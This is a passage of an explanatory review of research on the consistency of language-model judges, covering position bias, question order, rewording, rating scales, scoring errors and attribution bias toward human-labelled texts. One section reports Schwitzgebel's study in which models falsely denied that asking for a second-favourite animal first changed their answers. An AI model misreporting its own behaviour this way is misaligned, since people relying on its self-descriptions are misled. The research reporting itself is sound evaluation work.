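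Won and colleagues find the letter a model picks most often in each order and count the dilemma as locked if that letter stays the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. Opus's extremity was 0.62 on the 7 dilemmas where it followed the content, so the 0.34 was an average of fairly firm choices on those 7 and almost no extremity on the 11 locked ones.

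A model with no preference will sometimes appear locked by chance. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, heads and tails each get a majority 41.2% of the time, and the rest are ties. Two sets of 20 tosses therefore have the same majority in 2 × 0.412² = 33.9% of cases, so a model choosing at random would appear locked on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are clearly above that number, but Sonnet's 9 is not, and Won and colleagues leave its case undecided.

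They then tested the models again through other forms of access.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Locked dilemmas | Share locked | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's command-line client | 11 of 18 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Direct connection to the model | 7 of 18 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Direct connection, reasoning enabled | 4 of 18 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Opus's choices were much firmer through one program than through another. The whole rise in extremity came between the first two conditions, and reasoning was off in both, although Won and colleagues describe the change as a progression toward access that permits more reasoning. Even in the third condition, Opus reasoned in only 127 of 720 runs. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a client adds to every conversation, may be at least part of the cause. When the team added a typical system prompt to the direct connection and changed nothing else, Opus's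 choices shifted by an average of 17 percentage points. The last two lock counts are close to or below the 6 expected by chance, so they don't establish that any lock remained.

Won and colleagues argue that 0.34 did not measure the model's opinion, because a low score can come from indifference or from a lock. They don't treat the higher figures as the model's true opinions either. A tester has to report the lock count alongside the score.

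The scoring program can also make a dilemma appear locked when it isn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its 40 runs on one dilemma, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". An early version of the team's program recorded a letter from these refusals as the model's choice, so the dilemma appeared locked. Testers should therefore keep the full text of each answer.

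#### The aesthetic questions

Won and colleagues also asked Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 eight questions of taste, which are closer to judgments of quality than the value dilemmas are. The models chose things such as a café name, a pair of colours or a melody. Opus scored 0.03 and Haiku 0.53, both lower than on the dilemmas. Won and colleagues didn't record how many of the eight questions were locked, so they conclude only that Haiku's choices were again more concentrated than Opus's, and that Opus might be indifferent or locked.

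The low score suggests a lock rather than random choice. Random choices rarely split exactly in half, so a model that tossed a fair coin 40 times per question would have an expected extremity of about 0.13. It would need roughly 700 runs per question to bring that down to 0.03. A model that always gives the same letter scores exactly 0 with any even number of runs. Opus was therefore probably answering these questions by letter, at least through that client. The probe covered only two models and eight questions, so it can't show how common this is in questions of taste. It also can't show whether the same thing happens with longer works that a model has to read.

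### When position matters most

The same model can have a strong position bias in one test and almost none in another, so a tester can't use the bias measured in one test to correct the results of another. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on every dilemma but was the most balanced of the three judges in *BayesJudge*. Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary by 794 to 1 but was locked on only one dilemma.

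The effect of order depends partly on how hard the choice is. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, gave five models factual questions with two possible answers. When the prompt included a passage containing the correct answer, order made little difference. For instance, Gemma 3 12B was right 92% of the time when the correct answer came first and 91% when it came second.

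Labruna and colleagues also showed the models 807 pairs of arguments from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each pair, one argument had persuaded the poster and a similar one had not. Gemma picked the persuasive argument 30% of the time when it came first and 82% when it came second. Across both orders, it picked the persuasive argument 56% of the time and the second argument 76% of the time. All five models favoured the second argument, although four had favoured the first when comparing answers to ordinary questions. Labruna and colleagues suggest this is because the stronger argument in online debates often comes later, as a reply. The five models are now old, and the task was harder than a user's normal question would be because the models weren't shown the post that the arguments were answering.

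Newer models' verdicts are also inconsistent when two works are nearly the same. A benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) launched in April has models compare two lightly edited versions of one story, in both orders. When both verdicts were decisive, the median model chose a different version after the swap in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did in 66%. Tossing a fair coin would give 50%. A judge that ignored the text and picked its preferred position 78% of the time would give 66%. Two versions of one story may well be equally good, which would justify an uncertain verdict but not a consistent lean toward one position.

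Repeating a question with the options in the same order won't reveal whether the order affects the verdict. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. Three runs in the same order agreed with each other 83–87% of the time. But the human edit won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, so the order determined whether people or AI appeared to be the better editors.

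*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a smaller effect, an advantage of only 2.1 percentage points for the first option. For 82.7% of combinations of question and model, all 33 runs gave the same answer, even though 12 of those runs reversed the order of the options. Changing which letter stood for which answer made no difference. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with shifts of up to 23 points on yes/no questions. These results are compatible with the larger effects in other tests if the models clearly preferred one answer to most of the questions.

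Yagubyan also reports position bias. The answer labelled A won the most runs on 21 of 29 tasks for GPT-4o-mini and on 17 for GPT-4.1-mini. The GPT-4.1-mini result could easily be due to chance, and the GPT-4o-mini result is hard to interpret because the label A is ambiguous.

Human judges can compare pieces of writing with little position bias. No More Marking, which runs writing assessments for schools, has recorded 37 million decisions in which a person chose the better of two scripts on a screen. The judges chose the left-hand script 51% of the time. The company also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, make 398 comparisons of stories by ten-year-olds, with the temperature set to 0. Swapping the order of the stories changed 23% of the model's choices, and it tended to prefer the second story.

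### Scores and longer lists

Scoring each story separately prevents a model from favouring the first or second story in a pair, but order can still affect the scores, because a model that uses a written scale is choosing from a list of descriptions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges on four datasets and found that they favoured particular positions in that list, which varied by model. When a prompt asked about several qualities at once, the order of the qualities also affected the scores. The writer could check whether the order of the scale matters by listing it from 10 down to 1 in half her runs.

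The order of the options can affect a ranking of many works more than a comparison of two. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), two older open models ranked texts written at five levels of humour and presented in random order. If order had no effect, the text that came first in the prompt would have finished last in about 20% of lists. It finished last in 39% of lists from one model and 67% from the other. Swapping two items is not enough for a list of five, which has 120 possible orders. A practical alternative is to rotate the list so that each item appears in each position equally often.

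### A choice can survive the swap and still be poor

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, had a model judge 30 pairs of short stories. In each pair, the same AI system had written one story from a complete set of instructions and the other from instructions given one at a time. When the team swapped the order of the two stories, the judge kept its preference on overall quality in 83.3% of pairs. But it agreed with a human reader about which story was better in only 40.0% of pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.078.

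The same judge was less consistent when choosing which story followed its instructions better. It kept its choice in 76.7% of pairs when their order was swapped, but it agreed with the human reader more often (63.3%, with a kappa of 0.544).

The low agreement on quality is partly due to differences between readers, since only one person read each pair and readers differed widely. When three people scored 100 other stories for originality, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.036, close to what random scoring would give. Models' scores for craft correlated fairly well, at 0.62, with the average of those three readers' scores. The 30 pairs show that a judge can pass the swap test and still disagree with the person who read the same pair, but they are too few, and the human verdicts too noisy, to show how often this happens.

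### Asking the questions in a different order

The order of questions can matter as well as the order of works, and it affects people's answers too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) recounts a Gallup poll of September 1997 in which half the respondents judged the honesty of Bill Clinton and then of Al Gore, and the other half judged Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore's was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was judged first, but 3 points when each was judged second.

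The same problem can affect a model, because its first answer becomes part of the context for its second. *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) demonstrated this with a question of pure taste. Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each in new conversations. They answered "octopus" 37 times out of 40, and Gemini chose the dolphin the other three times. Judged by repetition alone, this preference is very stable.

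Schwitzgebel then opened 12 new conversations, three per model, and first asked for the model's *second*-favourite animal. The answer was "octopus" in 11 of them. Asked next for their favourite, the models chose crows, ravens or the crow family in 8 of the 12, the octopus in 2, an owl in one and a humpback whale in one. The models usually answered "octopus" to whichever question came first.

In the ten conversations where the model had named the octopus as its second favourite and something else as its favourite, Schwitzgebel asked whether it would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for its favourite first. Every model said no or probably not. Grok and ChatGPT consistently estimated that they would name the octopus as their favourite 0% of the time or close to it, Claude's estimates ranged from 2% to 25%, and Gemini's were 0% and 30%. The observed rate was 92.5%. ChatGPT and Grok showed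 the same pattern with ice cream, where they tended to name mint chocolate chip as both their favourite and their second favourite. Claude's and Gemini's choices of flavour were less consistent to begin with.

Naming a crow as the favourite makes sense once the octopus has been ranked second, since one animal can't fill both places. The first answer is the unstable one, and the mistake is the denial. Schwitzgebel considers whether each conversation creates a separate speaker who really does prefer crows, but argues that even then an accurate reply would have mentioned that a different opening question would have produced a speaker who preferred octopuses.

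The experiment is small, and the octopus may be less dominant than it suggests. Schwitzgebel cites an earlier survey of 22 models by Sean Harrington, in which the octopus was still the most common favourite but received only 37% of answers, followed by the dolphin with 24% and the dog with 12%. Schwitzgebel says the difference could be due to the choice of models, the exact wording, updates or personal information available to the assistants. Harrington's figures cover only the favourite, so they are not evidence for or against the effect of asking about the second favourite first.

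Earlier answers also affect later ones when logic doesn't require it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open models pairs of yes/no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong didn't let the model answer the first question. The experiment inserted "Yes" or "No" as if the model had said it, and then measured

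coupling = log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after "No"

The two conversations differed in only one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the models' answers. Across 3,600 question pairs, the inserted answer shifted the answer to the second question, sometimes toward the same answer and sometimes toward the opposite one. In every model, removing a single pattern of internal activity left at most 17% of the effect. The prompt contained no instruction to be consistent. The models had at most 73 billion parameters and answered without reasoning, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a leading assistant.

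It isn't clear that order affects models more than people. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that question order shifted the results of a housing survey for all four models tested, while the shift among human respondents was indistinguishable from zero. But the study didn't directly compare the models' shifts with the human one, and the Gallup poll shows that people's answers can shift a lot.

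The writer might ask which story has the better ending before asking which is better overall. If the assistant says that T has the better ending, the second verdict is no longer a fresh judgment of the two stories. She should ask each question in its own new conversation. Asking the assistant whether the earlier question influenced it won't help, given how wrong Schwitzgebel's models were about themselves. To find out, she would have to ask the overall question with and without the question about endings before it, in both story orders, and compare how often each story wins.

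## Rewording the question

The writer has asked which story is "better" 40 times, half in each order, and S has won 26 times. She now asks which is "the stronger piece", again 20 times in each order, and S wins 24. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, since two sets of 40 runs would differ by at least this much about 82% of the time if the wording had no effect (Fisher's exact test).

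The result is also weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. The 95% interval for the change in S's share extends from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 16, and a fall would have been significant in Fisher's test only if S had won 16 runs or fewer. If the true shares were 65% and 60%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 1,500 runs of each wording.

The new runs are still useful. She can pool them with the first 40, but only if the two wordings mean the same thing. If they do, S's 50 wins in 80 runs give an interval of 52% to 72%, which narrowly excludes the even split that the first 40 runs couldn't rule out.

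### Telling a rewording from a new question

As a rough test, one question rewords another if a person couldn't answer the two differently without contradicting herself. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) make this distinction in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" must get the same answer. Whether euthanasia should be legal is a related question, since someone can oppose it morally and still want it to be legal.

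"Which is the stronger piece?" probably keeps the meaning of the original question. "Which did you enjoy more?" changes it, because people can enjoy stories they think are bad, and the answer to "Which would you send to a magazine?" also depends on what an editor needs. Some changes in meaning are less obvious. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used fifty wordings to ask a model for its preferences between pairs of names, cities or numbers. When asked which it "would put first", the model overwhelmingly chose whichever came first alphabetically or numerically.

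Researchers usually have a model write the rewordings and then check them by hand, some more strictly than others. Moore and colleagues reviewed all the English rewordings that GPT-4 wrote and removed three of 657 on controversial topics. One of the three changed a question about whether the government should offer undocumented immigrants a route to citizenship into one about whether doing so is the government's "responsibility". They also showed people sets of rewordings and asked whether all the questions in each set meant the same thing.

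In Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, a single author checked 1,000 rewordings of 200 opinion questions. Their sample question is whether higher education should be free, and its approved rewordings include whether free university would be *fair* and whether students have a *right* to it. A person can support free tuition as good policy but deny that anyone has a right to it, so some of the inconsistency in the results may reflect reasonable answers to different questions.

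The writer could ask an assistant for a dozen wordings, strike out those that fail the contradiction test, and show the rest to a friend. She should do this before running any of them, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss a wording that gave an awkward result as a bad paraphrase.

She has little reason to search for one best wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorted 50 prompts for model judges by six features, including how the prompt describes the judge's role ("You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge") and the grammar of the instruction. None of the six consistently raised agreement between models. Averaging over several wordings is safer, and it is better to add wordings than to add runs of each one. With W wordings and n runs of each, the variance of S's average share is roughly

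σ²/W + p(1 − p)/(Wn)

where p is the average share and σ is the standard deviation of the true shares across wordings. Suppose σ is 10 points. Eighty runs split between two wordings give a standard error of 8.9 points, while the same eighty split among eight wordings give 6.5.

### Ranking 200 films

The strongest evidence that a model's preferences persist when the question is reworded comes from Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*. They chose 200 films from two lists, one combining critics' rankings and the other based on worldwide box-office takings. Forty films appear on both lists, 80 only on the critics' list and 80 only on the box-office list. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba chose between pairs of these films. The standard question was "Which of these two films do you prefer?", followed by two titles with their years,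 and the model could answer only "A" or "B". Jee and Shaw set the temperature to 0 and randomized which film came first. Each model made 20,000 choices, 4,000 in each of five runs.

They turned the choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. It gives each film i a strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Suppose a model compares films X, Y and Z 15 times per pair. X beats Y 10 times, Y beats Z 10 times, and X beats Z 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/6 = 10/15, 2/3 = 10/15 and 4/5 = 12/15. (Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would do as well.) Real results are messier, so the software starts from a guess and keeps replacing each strength with

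π_i = w_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (π_i + π_j)]

until the numbers stop moving. Here w_i is the number of wins for film i, and n_ij is the number of times it met film j. For X the formula gives 22 / (15/6 + 15/5) = 4, so X has already settled.

The method can also rank films that were never compared directly. If X and Z had not been compared, the other two results would still imply that X beats Z 80% of the time. This is how 4,000 choices can rank 200 films, which form 19,900 possible pairs. After a first pass over all the films, Jee and Shaw's software concentrated on pairs of similar strength and on the upper part of the ranking, where another comparison is most informative.

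They compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, separate runs | All eight | 0.83–0.93 |
| "Prefer", "like more" and "closer to your taste" | Four larger models | 0.84–0.88 |
| Those three against a recommendation for a general audience | Four larger models | About 0.26–0.31 |

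The three preference wordings produced rankings that agreed with one another about as well as rankings from separate runs of a single wording, so rewording added little or no variation beyond that between runs. The comparison is fair because each ranking was based on 4,000 choices, but the wording test left out the smaller models.

Most of that existing variation is more likely to have come from the particular pairs in each run and the order of the two films than from models giving different answers to the same comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation between runs, 0.83, yet it gave the same answer every time when Jee and Shaw repeated individual comparisons. The choices were also coherent. Only 4–13% of trios formed a loop, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

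The 200 films range from *The Godfather* to *The Angry Birds Movie*, so a high correlation is easier to reach than it would be for films of similar quality. A model could reverse many close choices when the question is reworded and still produce much the same overall ranking. When the same question was repeated, most of the answers that changed involved films of similar strength. The study is therefore good evidence of a stable broad ordering, but much weaker evidence about a pair as close as S and T.

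### Films or reputations?

All eight models preferred critically acclaimed films with modest box-office takings to commercial hits that critics had left off their lists. They chose the acclaimed film in between 65.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 87.8% (GPT-5.4) of comparisons, and each company's larger model did so more often than its smaller one. The volume of discussion about the films can't explain this preference, since the median commercial hit had about twelve times as many user votes on IMDb.

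Much of the gap between the models' scores for these blockbusters and for acclaimed films matches the ratings of ordinary filmgoers, not only the views of critics. The commercial films had lower IMDb user ratings, with a median of 6.98 against 7.81. Before any adjustment, a commercial-only film scored 1.19 standard deviations below a film that had both acclaim and large takings. After Jee and Shaw adjusted for era, number of votes and user rating, the gap was 0.15, and user rating was the strongest single predictor in the analysis. Acclaim was still linked to higher scores, because after the same adjustments the acclaimed-only films scored 0.55 standard deviations above the films with both.

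The models were probably not judging the films, since the prompt contained only a title and a year. A model trained on decades of reviews, lists and ratings could produce the whole ranking by repeating what people tend to write about each film, and the ranking would be stable because the films' reputations are stable. Jee and Shaw leave open whether the models retrieve stored associations or work out each comparison some other way. They suggest repeating the test with the titles hidden, which would begin to show how much the rankings depend on the titles.

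Unlike *Pather Panchali*, which critics have written about for seventy years, the writer's stories S and T have no criticism that could keep a model's verdicts on them stable when the question is reworded.

The evidence from texts that models did read is thinner. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models rated stories consistently across different prompts but couldn't support the ratings with substantial reasons. In *Style over Substance?*, models reviewed scientific papers that had been rewritten in different styles, and changing the review instructions didn't alter the direction or significance of any effect of style. This makes the study's conclusions more credible, but the ratings of individual papers can change even when the average effect doesn't.

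### When the answer ought to change

The fall in correlation to about 0.3 for a general audience doesn't mean the models were inconsistent, since someone can love *Yojimbo* and still recommend *Spider-Man* to a room full of strangers. It makes the high correlations more convincing, because it shows that the models weren't producing the same list whatever the question. It also creates a practical problem, because a user who asks "What's worth watching?" could mean either question, and the two lead to very different lists.

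Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, found a similar mix of stability and change in the requirements models choose for a story. They wrote 200 requirements, 50 each about style, events, characters and setting, and asked six models to choose 20. One version of the instructions was basic, one stressed quality and one stressed creativity. Overall, the models chose style requirements 1.78 times as often as requirements about events, or roughly seven of the 20 against four.

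The preference for style didn't differ significantly between the three instructions, but the other choices changed when the instruction stressed creativity. Compared with the basic version, the models chose 19% fewer requirements about events, 29% fewer about characters and 36% more about setting. Whether this is evidence of instability depends on what one thinks the instruction asked. "Choose well" and "choose unconventionally" are different requests, and a novelist would also respond to them differently. The basic and quality versions are closer to rewordings, and they gave practically the same results for events and characters. Jung and colleagues measured preferences for planning a story, which may not match how a model judges a finished one.

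An answer can also be too stable. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) asked a model to name albums and varied the request with words such as "best" and "underrated". When the user liked Miles Davis, adding "underrated" made the model name *Kind of Blue* less often, but it was still the most common answer, even though it is among the most celebrated jazz records ever made. A tester who checked only whether the answer stayed the same would have counted this as a success.

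### Earlier tests on questions of value

Moore and colleagues' study is the main precedent for this kind of test. They put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to a range of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found the larger ones fairly consistent across rewordings, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question. Many researchers in 2024 had thought that models were too sensitive to wording to have consistent values. The models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. On related questions within a topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent when the topic was uncontroversial, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent.

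They also reported that large models were at least as consistent as their 165 human participants, but their measure favors the models. It tracks how far the probabilities of the answers move from one wording to the next, with a maximum of 0.46 when there are two possible answers. A person gives only one answer, so someone who switches from yes to no between two wordings scores the full 0.46. A model whose probability of "yes" drops from 60% to 40% has also switched its most likely answer, but it scores only about 0.07.

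In *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2024), Moore argues that a model can't be called biased if its answer changes when the question is rephrased, because bias implies acting similarly across situations. The same goes for taste. If an assistant picks S only when the question contains the word "better", it is hard to say that it prefers S.

Alhetelah and Ahmad tested five models, now old, at temperature 0. The three most consistent gave their majority answer to about 90% of the rewordings of a question, but a model that says "Yes" to nearly everything will also do well on that measure. After a correction for chance agreement (Cohen's kappa), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner scored between 0.64 and 0.67, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored only 0.31.

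### Changing the rating scale

Changing the wording of the answers while leaving the question alone has produced some of the clearest evidence against stable verdicts. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five leading models of the time rate job applicants' cover letters. Each letter came in two versions with the same content but a different cultural tone, such as more individualist or more collectivist. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales shifted the ratings significantly for five of the six cultural contrasts. Having the models rate the two letters separately instead of comparing them made a significant difference for three.

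The shifts between scales were small, at 0.03 to 0.09 on ratings converted to a 0-to-1 range, and the conversion may account for part of them. A judge with no preference can choose the midpoint of a five-point scale, which converts to 0.5. A four-point scale has no midpoint, so the same judge has to choose a rating that converts to 0.33 or 0.67. In a separate test with survey questions, Khan and colleagues reversed the answer scale or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

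Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it appeared to value some nationalities above others, but on a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. They conclude that the forced choice had largely created the preference. They may be right, but a company would also train a model to say "no preference" about whose life is worth more, so the neutral answer isn't obviously the sincere one. The effect may be smaller for texts, since Yagubyan's two judges seldom settled on a tie even though they could.

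The length of a scale also affects how stable the answers look. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models for moral judgments about healthcare. The typical model gave its most common answer in 68–84% of runs on five-point questions and 63–73% on seven-point ones. A longer scale gives a model more ways to depart from its usual answer, so a tester can't compare flip rates from scales of different lengths. She also can't assume that 7 out of 10 means the same as 3.5 out of 5. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models' scores on subjective tasks weren't fully consistent from one scale to another. Scores from 0 to 5 agreed best with human scores, and those from 0 to 10 agreed worst.

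How much rewording changes a model's opinions depends heavily on its training. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, gave eight open models 1,235 opinion questions, each with five rewordings of the answer scale and six orders of the options. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, sometimes reversed their opinion when the scale changed. Versions trained further to follow instructions varied about half as much. Moore and colleagues had found that base models were more consistent. Their measure may explain the conflict, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over the answers, whatever the wording, counts as consistent.

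### Letters and sentences

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, compared different ways of answering on a much larger scale. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages about short moral stories. A question could ask whether a character's action was "wrong" or whether it was "right". A consistent model that says the action was wrong should also deny that it was right. In one condition the model replied with a free sentence, and in another it picked a letter that stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

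When the question switched from one term to its opposite, the judgment moved by at least half the scale in 27% of cases when models answered with a letter and 8% when they answered in a free sentence. Free sentences may be steadier partly because the researchers left out replies that took both sides or no side, which were 15% of the free sentences and about 1% of the letter choices. A model can hedge in a sentence where it would otherwise waver, and that reply isn't counted. If it has to pick a letter, its choice is counted and may differ next time.

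The two formats otherwise ranked the stories similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.92. When models answered with a letter, they tended to choose the statement that repeated the word in the question. When they had to begin with "yes" or "no", every model leaned toward "no" in every language. Asking about both terms equally often and averaging the results cancels these biases, just as asking in both orders cancels a preference for the first story.

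Similar wordings can produce different verdicts. When Huang and colleagues switched from one pair of terms to another, such as from wrong/right to oppose/support, the letter-based judgments of the stories correlated at 0.82. When they switched models instead, the correlation was 0.72. Changing the terms therefore altered the results somewhat less than changing the model did, although "Was it wrong?" and "Do you oppose it?" arguably fail the contradiction test.

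### How much of the instability does the test create?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies came from how the answers were scored. They gave seven models six sets of questions in 12 formats and scored the answers in two ways. The traditional method uses fixed rules. For multiple choice, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without checking what the model would have written. In the second method, another model judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

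Most of the apparent variation between formats came from how the replies were scored. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 formats when fixed rules scored the replies, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model scored them instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The accuracy ranking of four open models also became more consistent across formats, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

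This objection also applies to some tests of verdicts. In Won and colleagues' study of dilemmas, the program that recorded Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals as choices made the same kind of mistake. A program that relies only on the first word of a reply to a negative question makes it too. Asked "Do you not agree with what X did?", a model can begin with "Yes" and go on to say either that it agrees or that it doesn't. Huang and colleagues found that a fixed reading of the first word contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31% of such replies, compared with 3% for plain questions.

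But average accuracy can stay steady across formats even when individual answers change, because as many answers may improve as get worse. Hua and colleagues also had people check 50 questions from each set, with one model answering each question in all 12 formats. The answer was right every time or wrong every time for 73% of the questions, so for the other 27% at least one change of format affected whether the answer was right. On the hardest set, of graduate-level science, that figure was 48%. Because people carefully judged the answers and the model ran at temperature 0, neither scoring rules nor deliberate randomness can explain these results. Steady averages are fine for ranking models, but they don't assure someone with a single question that its format won't affect the answer.

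All of their questions also have correct answers, which help keep a capable model consistent however the tester phrases things, while nothing comparable steadies a verdict on two unpublished stories. Reading the replies more accurately also can't remove an effect that the format has on the replies themselves. When GPT-4o chose "No preference" on one scale and ranked nationalities on another, the program recorded both answers correctly, but the format had changed what the model answered.

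The writer's safest option is to ask "Which is better, S or T?" and let the assistant reply in a sentence, with a tie allowed. The answer to "Is S better than T?" can be affected by any habits the model has in answering yes-or-no questions. "Isn't S better?" is worse, because an opening "yes" or "no" may be ambiguous and the question hints at the answer she wants.

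## Changing what the model is told about the author and the user

The writer now adds one false sentence to her question: "An AI wrote S." She changes nothing else and asks 20 times in each order. S wins 12 of the 40 runs, compared with 26 of 40 when she gave no author for either story. If the sentence had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The best estimate of the fall is 35 percentage points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 53 (95% interval). That estimate is close to the 40 points S lost when it came second instead of first.

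A model shows attribution bias when its verdict on an unchanged text shifts because of a label about who or what wrote it.

### One pair of texts, three sets of labels

If a model prefers stories by people to stories by AI systems, it may be responding to the writing or to the information about who wrote it. To separate the two, a tester has to keep the text of the stories the same and change only the stated author.

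The usual design has three conditions. In the blind condition, the model gets two texts, one by a person and one by an AI system, with no authors. In the correctly labelled condition, it also gets the true author of each. In the falsely labelled condition, the tester swaps the two labels. The effect of the labels is

label effect = P(AI text chosen | labels swapped) − P(AI text chosen | labels correct)

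Both terms concern the same pair of texts, so their merits cancel out. For example, the effect is 0 for a judge that chooses the AI system's text 80% of the time in both conditions, and 100 points for one that always chooses the text with a person's name on it. The writer's 35 points aren't quite comparable, because she labelled only one story and compared the result with no label. Swapping both labels should usually change the verdict more.

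*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) illustrates why the texts have to stay fixed. Even without labels, most of the judges it tested gave higher average scores to their own work than to other models' work. This difference, which could be mistaken for favouritism, disappeared after an adjustment for the quality of the work and the strictness of each judge. Labels did affect scores, whoever had done the work. Most often, judges raised the score when the label named them as the source and lowered it when the label named another model.

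### Queneau's bus passenger

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran the fullest test of attribution bias in literary judgment, using the same experiment on people and models. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story, about an argument on a bus and its aftermath, in 99 different styles. They chose 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. For each style, the human and model judges saw both versions and chose the one that matched it better.

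Each of the 556 people judged five pairs under a single condition, so nobody could notice the labels changing. Thirteen models, none newer than mid-2025, judged the same pairs three times each. The original labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The table shows how often the judges chose the AI system's version, including in several follow-up experiments.

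| Judges and labels | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| The same neutral labels, temperature 0 | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |
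| Models, "an award-winning AI" and "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| 14 models judging texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions and the models showed no preference. Labels shifted both groups toward whichever text was labelled as a person's, but the shift was 2.5 times as large in the models. Each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than the people did as a group. The effect was smallest in Llama 4 Maverick and largest in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one clear outlier. Even without that outlier, the models' average effect was well above the human figure.

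One of the original labels named Queneau, a celebrated author, as well as distinguishing a person from a machine, so Haverals and Martin also tried neutral labels, and then labels that described the AI as award-winning. They call the results comparable to the first, but the effect was about a third smaller with the neutral labels and over 40% smaller with the award-winning AI. Some of the original 34.3 points probably came from Queneau's name or from the contrast between "written" and "generated". People saw only the original labels, so the ratio of 2.5 applies only to those, and how people would respond to the neutral labels is unknown. If the human effect stayed at 13.7 points, the models' effect would still be larger.

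The temperature-0 experiment rules out deliberate randomness as the source of the effect.

Some peculiarity of GPT-4's writing might also have made the labels matter more. Haverals and Martin tested this by adding GPT-4 to the 13 judges, having all 14 models write in all 30 styles, and having all 14 judge every text against Queneau's. The label effect was 25.8 points over 17,596 judgments. It ranged from −6.7 to +70 points across the 196 combinations of judge and author, but every judge favored the human label on average.

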